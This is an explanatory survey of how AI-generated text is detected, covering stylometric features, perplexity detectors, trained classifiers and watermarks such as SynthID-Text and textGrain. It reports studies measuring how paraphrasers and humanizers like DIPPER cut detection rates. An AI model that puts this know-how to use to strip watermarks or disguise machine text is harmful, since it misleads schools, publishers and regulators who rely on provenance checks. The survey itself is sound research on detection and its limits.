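# Stylometric detection of AI-generated text and its vulnerability to paraphrasing

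## What stylometry measures, and how it was used to detect AI-written tweets

Stylometry measures writing habits to infer who or what wrote a text. Most of these habits are small, such as sentence length, comma frequency and how soon a word is repeated. Writers seldom think about them while writing, so the measurements tend to stay fairly steady across an author's texts. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used counts of ordinary words to identify who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*, and later researchers used richer measurements to identify cybercriminals on underground forums. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) recounts this history and notes that classifiers have long been vulnerable to writers who deliberately imitate another person's style.

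In recent years researchers have used the same measurements to test whether a text was written by a person or a language model. The method still has its old weakness, because software can now imitate a writing style or reword a text until the counts change. How much this matters depends on which features a detector counts.

### Terms and error rates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. It generates text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. A detector scores a finished text, with higher scores for text that looks more machine-made, and flags it as AI if the score exceeds a threshold that the user sets. Stylometric detectors compute the score from writing habits. Others use perplexity (how improbable the text is according to a language model), a hidden watermark,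 or a neural network trained on labelled examples.

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of AI texts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Suppose a school checks 1,100 essays, 100 of them written by AI, using a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 90 of the AI essays and 50 of the 1,000 human essays, so more than a third of the flagged essays are the students' own work.

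Unlike these two rates, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the strict thresholds a school would need. Some papers report accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

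Paraphrasing rewords a text while keeping its meaning, without aiming for a particular author's style. Style transfer rewrites a text to match the style of a chosen author or group. A humanizer is a tool designed to rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing, and it may use paraphrasing, style transfer or both. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers of a detection contest, puts “machine-humanized” text in a separate category from human text that a machine had polished.

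### Three groups of features

*Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland et al., 2023) addresses the threat of someone hijacking a trusted news account and using a language model to post from it. Tweets are short and give a neural classifier little meaning to work with, so Kumarage and colleagues tested whether counts of stylistic features could compensate. They believed they were the first to use stylometry to separate AI text from human text, although Fröhling and Zubiaga had published a feature-based detector for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the news generator Grover in 2021.

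The features fall into three groups. Phraseology covers the number of words, sentences and paragraphs, and the mean and standard deviation of words per sentence, words per paragraph and sentences per paragraph. Punctuation covers the total number of marks and the mean count of particular ones, including exclamation marks, semicolons, dashes, @ and #. Linguistic diversity covers lexical richness and readability.

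The measure of richness is based on the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The plain ratio falls as a text grows, even if the style stays the same, because new words become scarcer. The moving-average version slides a window of fixed size along the text one word at a time, computes the ratio inside each window and averages the results. For example, with a window of five words, “the cat saw the dog and the dog ran” gives five windows with ratios of 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, so the average is 0.8. The plain ratio is 0.67, because six of the nine words are different.

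Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Most prose scores between 0 and 100, with higher scores for easier text. This message has 20 words in two sentences, with 26 syllables: “The city closed the river bridge last night because a beam is cracked. Please use another road until next week.” That makes 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, for a score of 86.7. A town hall might put the same news this way: “The municality closed the river bridge yesterday evening due to structural cracking, so please use alternative routes until next week.” This version also has 20 words, but in one sentence and with 36 syllables, so it scores 34.3, which is 52 points lower for the same meaning.

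The sentence count also drops from two to one, the mean sentence length doubles, and a comma appears where there was none. Lexical richness stays the same, with 19 different words out of 20 in both versions. Rewording therefore affects some features more than others, and a change in one feature hurts a detector only if it moves a machine-written text into the range of human texts.

### Two detectors for a Twitter timeline

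Kumarage and colleagues used these features in two designs. One, a fusion network, classifies a tweet or batch of tweets as written by a person or a machine. It uses RoBERTa, a neural network from 2019 that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. They first tuned RoBERTa on labelled human and AI tweets. For each input, they then appended the normalized stylometric features to the embedding and passed the combined list through two layers that shrink it and two more that output a probability of AI authorship. They joined the tweets in each batch into a single text, separated by line breaks.

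The other design, StyloCPA (stylometric change point agreement), is for the hijacking case, where the early tweets in a timeline are human-written and the later ones are not. It measures each stylistic feature in every tweet, which gives one series of numbers per feature. The PELT algorithm then searches each series for change points, where the statistical behaviour shifts abruptly, and applies a penalty for each one it adds to avoid flagging minor fluctuations. If at least 15% of the features show a change point, StyloCPA reports a change of author and places it at the tweet on which most of those features agree. The 15% threshold was chosen by searching for the value that located changes most accurately.

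They gathered human tweets on climate change, Covid-19 and opposition to vaccines, then tuned four language models on those tweets so that the output would match them in topic and style. Three of the models were different sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the fourth was GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They also tested the fusion network on TweepFake, a public collection of human and machine tweets that includes output from some cruder generators. The accuracies were as follows.

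| Detector | 1 tweet | 5 tweets | 10 tweets | 20 tweets | TweepFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric features alone | 0.771 | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| RoBERTa alone | 0.807 | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.896 |
| Both together | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.911 |

Features alone did worse than RoBERTa in every column, but they beat a plain count of which words occur, which scored 0.718 on single tweets, so style does carry a signal. The main evidence for stylometry here is in the bottom row, where adding the features to RoBERTa cut the error rate on single tweets from 19.3% to 12.5%. That is a sizeable gain for a handful of counts that take almost no computation. On batches of 20, the gain is about one percentage point, and it reflects very few cases, because Kumarage and colleagues kept the total number of tweets constant and so had only 5,000 ÷ 20 = 250 timelines of that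 length.

StyloCPA found the exact change point in 82.2% of cases, on timelines of 25 tweets where a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Running the same change-point search on the fusion network's probabilities found it in 79.5%. If answers within two tweets of the change point count as correct, the two methods are nearly equal, at 89.2% and 88.9%. StyloCPA's main advantage is that it has very little to train. With only 50 training timelines, it was the best of all the methods at detecting that the author had changed.

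Punctuation and phraseology mattered most, and the two diversity features least, probably because one tweet is too short to give a reliable richness or readability score. The diversity features mattered more in the author-change task, which used longer timelines.

It is doubtful how far these results apply today, because the generators are long obsolete and, even within the experiment, accuracy fell slightly as generator size increased. Kumarage and colleagues also did not test paraphrased text, so their figures cover only text from generators trained on real tweets, with no other steps taken to evade detection.

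Tuning on human tweets makes a much larger difference with a newer model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated tweets on eleven controversial topics with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, and compared them with human tweets. They used an effect size that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every AI tweet exceeded every human tweet. Before tuning, GPT-4o's tweets tended to have more emojis (0.92), greater length (0.60) and more contractions (0.39). After tuning, these effects were 0.05, 0.08 and −0.02. The accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier trained on each version's own output fell from 99.9% to 71.6%. Dawkins and colleagues did not test a detector built on hand-counted features, but several features that such a detector would use barely differed between human and AI tweets after tuning.

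### Why style does not reveal falsehood

Kumarage and colleagues worried about misinformation, but detecting that a machine wrote a text does not show that the text is false. Schuster and colleagues tested this distinction directly. They used the word "stylometry" broadly to include their detector, the classifier that came with Grover, which is a neural network that learns style from examples without hand-defined features. It detected machine authorship with 94% accuracy in whole articles and 95% where a machine had added a single sentence to a human article.

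They then tested whether the detector could tell true text from false. They used Grover's generator to extend CNN articles with short answers to questions about the articles, and annotators labeled the answers true or false. After being tuned on this task, the detector reached 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class. Part of that accuracy came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%.

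In another experiment they took *New York Times* articles and reversed some of the statements, deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting it in others so that the total number of these words stayed the same. The detector scored 53%, hardly better than chance, with two changed statements and 65% with ten.

People tend to change how they write when they lie, and earlier work used those changes to detect deception. A language model's style doesn't change in this way, because it produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. Checking the facts did help. Two volunteers judged the CNN answers, and the one with access to outside sources scored 0.84 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while the one without scored 0.68. Two people are a small sample, but the difference is in the expected direction. For the hijacked news account, StyloCPA could at best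 date the takeover, and someone would still have to read the tweets to judge whether they were true.

### Larger feature sets and newer models

Feature-based detection has continued, with far more features. Much of the testing happens at PAN, a workshop series on stylometry and text forensics that has organised 82 shared tasks since 2007 (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). In a 2025 entry that relied on stylometry alone, *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) used software to annotate the grammar of each text. They then counted 4,594 features drawn from the annotations: runs of up to three dictionary forms, runs of up to four parts of speech, pairs of grammatically linked words, and markers such as tense and number. A hand-picked set of 195 features had consistently done worse in their earlier trials. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a long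 series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, on 563,571 texts.

The system reached an AUROC of 0.958 on the ordinary test set and 0.884 on texts that other contestants had produced to evade detection. Averaged over all the sources in the final evaluation, the AUROC was 0.793, with a false positive rate of 13.1% and a detection rate of 79.9%. The winning entry scored 0.853. A much simpler baseline that only weights words by rarity scored 0.838, so thousands of grammatical features gave no advantage over plain vocabulary. Ochab and colleagues consider the approach easier to explain than a neural network and light on computing power, but worse at generalising.

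*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used only 14 features, after removing redundant ones such as the Flesch score from an initial 26. A simple linear classifier using these features separated human from AI text with an average accuracy of 91.7% across eight open models and five kinds of writing. Accuracy was 99.1% for Qwen 7B, a small model, but 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the eight. It was also lower for two commercial models, at 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Hand-counted features therefore still work on recent models, but with an error rate of about one in five on the harder ones.

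The two most dependable features in that work were lexical diversity and entropy, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. AI documents had a type-token ratio about two standard deviations above the human mean. Dawkins and colleagues found the opposite in tweets, where untuned models repeated themselves more than people did. Length may explain part of the difference, because untuned models write longer tweets and the plain type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer. Still, a rule learned on one kind of text could give the wrong answer on another. A survey by Terčon and colleagues, which *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) summarises, concluded that no single feature can establish authorship and that the useful features change with the generator and the dataset.

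Researchers still combine stylometric features with a neural classifier, as Kumarage and colleagues did. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, combined 44 stylometric features with a successor of RoBERTa and a classifier based on sequences of letters and words. This combination scored an AUROC of 0.979 on PAN's 2025 test set and 0.891 on the 2026 one. Condrey chose the 44 features after a bad experience in another task, where detectors had to tell AI-written solutions to problems from human-written ones. One feature in that task was the presence of a "Final Answer" label, which the model DeepSeek-R1 tends to add to its mathematics solutions. The label appeared in 93.6% of the training texts but in none of the test texts, most of which came from business, finance and coding.

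## How perplexity detectors, trained classifiers and watermarks differ from stylometry

A stylometric detector needs only the text and some labelled human and AI writing to compare it with. Perplexity detectors need a language model that reports probabilities, trained classifiers need many examples to train a network, and watermark detectors need a secret key. These methods pick up signals that stylometric features such as sentence length and comma counts miss.

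| Method | What the checker needs | What a positive result means | How much text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometry | Labelled human and AI texts of a similar kind | The writing habits resemble those in the AI samples | One tweet gives a weak signal, 20 a strong one |
| Perplexity | A language model with readable probabilities | The text is unusually predictable to that model | Unreliable on short texts |
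| Trained classifier | A trained network, or paid access to one | The text resembles AI writing in general | Less accurate on short texts |
| Watermark | The provider's key, or access to its detector | That provider's model probably wrote or processed some of the text | A few hundred tokens, more after editing |

### Perplexity

Suppose a language model reads a text of T tokens and gives the token at position t the probability p_t, based on the tokens before it. Then

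perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a perplexity of 2.83. If a token with probability 0.01 replaces one of the 0.5 tokens, the perplexity rises to 7.52. In a 400-token text, the same swap would raise it by only about 1%, which is why short texts give erratic scores.

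Generators mostly pick probable tokens, so their output tends to have low perplexity. But text on some subjects has high perplexity whoever writes it, and the checker seldom has the prompt that would explain an unusual subject. Fast-DetectGPT (Bao et al., 2024) therefore compares each token with its alternatives. At each position, it takes the log probability of the actual token and subtracts the average expected if the model had drawn the token itself. It then adds up the differences and divides the total by its expected spread. AI text tends to score well above zero.

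Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published the same year, uses two related models. It divides the log of the text's perplexity under the first model by a measure of how improbable the second model's predictions for the same passage are under the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays fairly steady. A low ratio suggests that the text is AI-generated.

These refinements still need a threshold, and thresholds become outdated. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) ran Binoculars with its official pair of models, two versions of Falcon-7B, and found that the official threshold flagged almost no AI text in the paper's development data. The replacement threshold allowed a 5% false positive rate on 92 human texts, which were also used in the evaluation. This is fair for ranking detectors but of little help to a school that has to choose a threshold in advance.

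### Non-native writers and false positives

People writing in a language they are still learning also tend to produce text with low perplexity, because they rely on common words and familiar constructions. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but very few essays by American eighth graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

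Later results are better. Hans and colleagues found Binoculars equally accurate on learners' essays before and after grammar correction. Commercial detectors now produce few false positives on text that predates ChatGPT. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran et al., 2026) ran Pangram 4, a commercial trained classifier, on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, and Pangram flagged none. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero produced no false positives, but Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495 human passages (3.8%).

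The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release when only the label "AI" counted. Also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. All these later figures for commercial detectors are averages over many writers, so they could hide a higher rate among language learners.

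### Training a classifier on mirrored texts

A trained classifier uses whatever differences separate its human and AI examples. Some of those differences are accidents of the dataset, like the "Final Answer" label in Condrey's task.

Pangram's training method is designed to remove such accidents. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes pairing human texts with AI "mirrors" that closely match their content. To mirror a restaurant review, the prompt might ask for a new review of the same restaurant with the same star rating and length. In *DAMAGE* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, a model might mirror a student essay by first suggesting a title and then writing an essay of the same length under it. Since topic and length match, the classifier has to rely on how the text is written.

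Generating mirrors for tens of millions of human texts would cost too much, so Emi and Spero train a first version on a smaller set, run it over the large pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags as AI-generated. They add these to the training set with new mirrors and continue training. Most of the effort therefore goes into human writing that looks like AI writing, the source of false accusations.

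A positive result is ambiguous when a person wrote the text and an AI polished it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram flagged in their original form. After light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct as evidence that an AI touched the wording, but they are false accusations if taken to mean that the researcher didn't write the abstract. Pangram has since moved towards scoring the degree of AI involvement, which avoids labelling every text as either human or AI but leaves the school or journal to decide how much is too much.

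### Asking a general model

Until recently, chatbots did badly when asked whether an AI had written a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the newest models match trained detectors. Co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram and co-wrote the company's technical report.

The study used 37,575 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Each model received one document at a time and a prompt with no examples, and had no web access or other tools. It had to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, quote evidence for each judgment and estimate the AI's share. A share of at least 0.5 counted as AI. Ten models judged the whole collection, and 72 models, released from July 2024 onwards, judged a sample of 860 documents.

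On the full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon classified the prose correctly 98–99% of the time, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1. Gemini and Pangram each detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, a difference too small to rank them.

This comparison excludes cases of human ideas in AI prose, because the benchmarks count even the lightest AI edit as AI prose and Pangram does not. The best models got 77–81% of those cases right in the 860-document sample. This ability is recent. Across all cases in that sample, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol was also cheaper than Pangram, at $27 per 1,000 documents against $376.

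Public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also used newer texts. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after every model's release, the models' labels matched Pangram's 93–98% of the time. Nobody knew for certain who had written those articles, so this measures agreement more than accuracy.

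Another concern was that the models might simply be relying on dates. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes included the argument that a text was too old to be AI-written, and when they did so for AI prose built on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four verdicts per question for each of the three leading models, no more than running the same prompt twice. Dates therefore caused some bad mistakes but did not explain the overall result.

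With small changes to the prompt, the models could also identify the source. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other labs. A stylometric program could count some of the clues that it and other models cited, such as GPT's missing serial commas, the spaces around Claude's dashes, and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

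Human authors are harder to identify because there is usually no short list of candidates. Mosteller and Wallace had only a few candidates for the *Federalist Papers*. Without a candidate list, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and on none by people it rated as unknown.

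This goes beyond stylometry, because the models use subject matter as well as style. When Gemini 4 Argon reworded texts to disguise the author, accuracy on a separate set of private reviews fell from about 41% to 15% for both models tested. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because a paper's topic and arguments survive rewording.

### The green-list watermark

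All the methods so far depend on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and a person can leave the same traces. A watermark is a deliberate pattern, and the software engineer Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by chance than to reproduce a watermark.

*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) describes the best-known research scheme for watermarking, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model chooses a token, a keyed function uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list usually holds 25% or 50% of the vocabulary. The model then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, which makes them more likely without ruling out the red ones.

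Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without running the language model. For g green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

z = (g − cT) ÷ √(Tc(1 − c))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. With T = 200 and c = 0.5, unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, so a text with 130 has a z-score of 4.24. Detectors often use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would exceed by chance about once in 30,000 cases.

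If rewriting replaces half of the scored tokens, the surviving half still contributes about 65 green tokens, but the new half contributes only the 50 expected by chance. The total is 115 and the expected z is 2.12, well below the threshold of 4. A longer text can make up for this, because z grows with the square root of the length. The original needs about 180 tokens to reach the threshold, and the half-rewritten version about 710.

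Counting only the replaced tokens understates the damage to the watermark, because each token also determines the lists for the next one. If edits replace a quarter of the tokens at scattered places, about 44% of the scores lose the original signal.

### SynthID-Text and Claude's version

Unlike the green list, which changes the odds of each word, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" might both be likely. With the watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine the choice, instead of the usual arbitrary random number. Across many sentences each word still turns up about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it.

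SynthID-Text embeds its watermark by choosing tokens in a tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, scores them with a watermarking key, and advances the winners until one is left. Watermarked text therefore contains unusually many high-scoring tokens. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces the idea to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022.

A watermark works only where the model has several plausible tokens to choose from. Arithmetic, exact facts and most code offer few such choices, so they carry little signal. After "2 + 2 =", for example, only one token is sensible. A human text in which Claude corrected only a few commas also carries little signal.

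### What providers had shipped by December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has led providers of generative AI to add watermarks to ordinary products by requiring them to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support it, including several released before August. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably under non-default sampling settings. Only eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses can use the detector.

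Anthropic warns that the detector may miss text that is very short, or that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other writing, so a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. A positive result therefore shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Anthropic contrasts the detector with Pangram, which has no key and relies on tells such as frequent use of "quietly" or of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y".

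Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots since 2024 and has released the code (InfoQ, 2026). The public SynthID Detector that Google launched in October 2026 checks images, video and audio, according to GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), so a teacher cannot use it on an essay.

BTW Media reported that OpenAI had earlier held back a text watermark, partly out of concern that it would discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing aid. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that businesses using OpenAI's API could turn on textGrain immediately, and that ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry it within weeks. Only approved researchers and institutions can apply to use the detector.

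On 2 December the French company Mistral published its own scheme, with a detection rate of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### How much rewriting a watermark survives

In OpenAI's own tests, with a target false positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on psychology topics. OpenAI also tested 400-token texts in which synonyms replaced some of the words. The detection rate fell from 92% to 66% with 10% of the words replaced, and to 17% with 25% replaced, as 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in *China Science Daily*. Like the green list, textGrain uses the surrounding context to steer each choice, so changing a word probably spoils the evidence from its neighbours too.

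A better detector can recover some of the signal without changing the watermark. Mansouri and colleagues paraphrased green-list texts up to eight times in a row. After paraphrasing, some passages keep many green tokens while others lose nearly all of them, so a single count for the whole text dilutes the remaining signal. Their detector computes z in a sliding window, paraphrases the text further and measures how much each window's z changes. On texts of 1,500 tokens, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.912 after eight rounds.

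The scores of Binoculars and two neural detectors fell from 0.91–0.96 to 0.41–0.44 over the same eight rounds. The comparison is harsher on these detectors than it looks, because Mansouri and colleagues also paraphrased the human texts. By the eighth round a machine had reworded every text, which left little difference in wording to detect. The watermark detector had the easier task of determining whether a text had originally contained the key's pattern.

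## What paraphrasing does to each kind of detector

Rewording changes most of what detectors measure. New words change the vocabulary counts and the probability of each token. Merging or splitting sentences changes sentence length, punctuation and readability, as in the two versions of the bridge notice. Each replaced token also weakens the evidence of a watermark. But a reworded text usually keeps its facts and often stays roughly the same length.

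Rewording can also add patterns that a detector recognises, because the paraphraser is usually a language model itself. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine detectors on AI texts altered in different ways. When synonyms replaced about a fifth of the words, Binoculars' detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 30%, because the synonyms were less probable than the words they replaced. Two trained classifiers lost less than 0.03 of AUROC, although they had caught under a quarter of the AI texts to begin with. When a language model paraphrased the whole text, Binoculars still caught 68%, probably because a paraphrasing model also favours probable words. Style transfer can have the same side effect. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025), it raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

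### DIPPER and the provider's log

Shill and Nandi's test used DIPPER, a paraphraser that Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built for *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* to test how well the detectors of the time worked on paraphrased text. They took their training data from novels with more than one English translation, since two translations of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other. This gave them 6.3 million pairs, which they used to tune a model with 11 billion parameters. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs in context, whereas most earlier paraphrasers worked one sentence at a time. It has one setting for how many words to change and another for how much to reorder.

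Krishna and colleagues had three language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then paraphrased each continuation once. These were the detection rates for text from GPT-2 XL, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | Original | Light paraphrase | Heaviest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
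| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 15.8% | 28.5% |

DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, checks whether small changes make a text less probable, and paraphrasing removed nearly all of its ability to detect AI text. OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero detected little AI text even before paraphrasing, and OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. RankGen, which scores how well a passage continues its prompt, flagged more AI text after paraphrasing. Krishna and colleagues think this happened because the paraphrases were poorer continuations.

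In their proposed defence, the provider stores every output of its model and compares a submitted text with this log instead of analysing style. Since a paraphrase keeps the meaning and many of the words, the search should find the original as a close match. The better of the two search methods looked for shared words, and the final score was the word overlap with the best match. With 15 million outputs in the log, this method detected 97.3% of paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

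The log has to be large to be useful, but a larger log makes false matches more likely. On the Wikipedia-like text, the detection rate was 90.0% with one million outputs. The method caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token passages and needed about 50 tokens to work well. It also cannot cover open models that people run on their own computers, and it requires a provider to keep every user's outputs and answer questions about them. A match would be ambiguous in the same way as a watermark, because if a student had asked a chatbot to correct an essay, the corrected essay would be in the log.

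### Stylometric features under paraphrasing

*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) tests hand-crafted features, which Krishna and colleagues did not. It uses five: average word length, lexical diversity, punctuation frequency, the spread of sentence lengths, and the share of very common words such as "the" and "of". It compares these features with Binoculars, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and every combination of the three, with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) making the final decision. The paraphrased test set contains 201 AI texts rewritten by GPTinf, a commercial humanizer, and 201 human texts.

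| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 | 0.196 |
| RoBERTa + Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 | 0.188 |
| Features + Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 | 0.170 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.135 |
| Features + RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.099 |
| Features | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.053 |

The two best detectors on unaltered text both included Binoculars, and paraphrasing reduced the performance of every detector with Binoculars more than that of any detector without it. Shportko and Verbitsky conclude that performance trades off against resilience. Their figures support only the weaker claim that the features lost least, because the combination of all three still performed best after paraphrasing, by a very small margin.

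Even that result is weakly supported. The "before" scores come from a test set of about 74,000 texts and the "after" scores from 402, so part of each drop may come from the change of texts rather than from paraphrasing. After paraphrasing, no two detectors differ significantly by the paper's own corrected threshold. The score of 0.668 is also poor. On a set that is half AI, a detector that flagged every text would have an ordinary F1 of 0.667. If the table uses that version of F1, the features' score held steady but was about what flagging every text would achieve.

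A newer model that combines stylistic features with embeddings that capture meaning seems to withstand paraphrasing better (Tasnim and Khondoker, 2026, *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling*). It reached 80.98% accuracy on a balanced dataset, and its F1 fell by only 2.52% after paraphrasing. Word count was by far its most useful feature.

Relying on word count makes the robustness much less impressive. Word count separates the classes only if the AI texts in a dataset happen to be longer or shorter than the human ones, and it survives rewording because many paraphrases are about as long as their originals. A student and a chatbot asked for 500 words will both write about 500. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) calls length a spurious shortcut and controls for it by pairing each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word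 count. The paper's stylometric model, which also used the perplexity of each sentence, still had an AUROC of 0.9996 on the kind of text it was trained on, almost the same as the best neural classifier. So style can carry a strong signal without relying on length. But the paper's results for rewritten text cover only five neural classifiers, not the stylometric model.

### Why rewritten text is sometimes easier to detect

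Baidya and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, lightly rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two datasets. They tested five classifiers on both datasets, and AUROC rose in nine of the ten comparisons. After a second, heavier rewrite of the same texts, four of the five classifiers scored below their original AUROC on both datasets.

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) seems to contradict the first of these results. Its abstract states that detectors "fail catastrophically" on text that a model has paraphrased several times, but the detailed results below are more mixed. All are AUROCs for distinguishing AI text from unaltered human text.

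| Study | Rewriting | Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shill and Nandi | DIPPER, one round | Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 |
| Shill and Nandi | DIPPER, one round | Average token probability | 0.752 | 0.693 |
| Baidya and colleagues | Qwen, one light round | BERT classifier | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| Baidya and colleagues | Qwen, light then heavy | BERT classifier | 0.964 | 0.879 |
| Zha and colleagues | Three rounds | RADAR | 0.793 | 0.797 |
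| Zha and colleagues | Three rounds | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Zha and colleagues | Three rounds | Binoculars | 0.579 | 0.428 |

The number of paraphrasing rounds is a weak explanation. Baidya and colleagues also changed the instructions when they added a round, so their data cannot separate the effects of the two changes. In PADBen, three rounds had no effect on RADAR.

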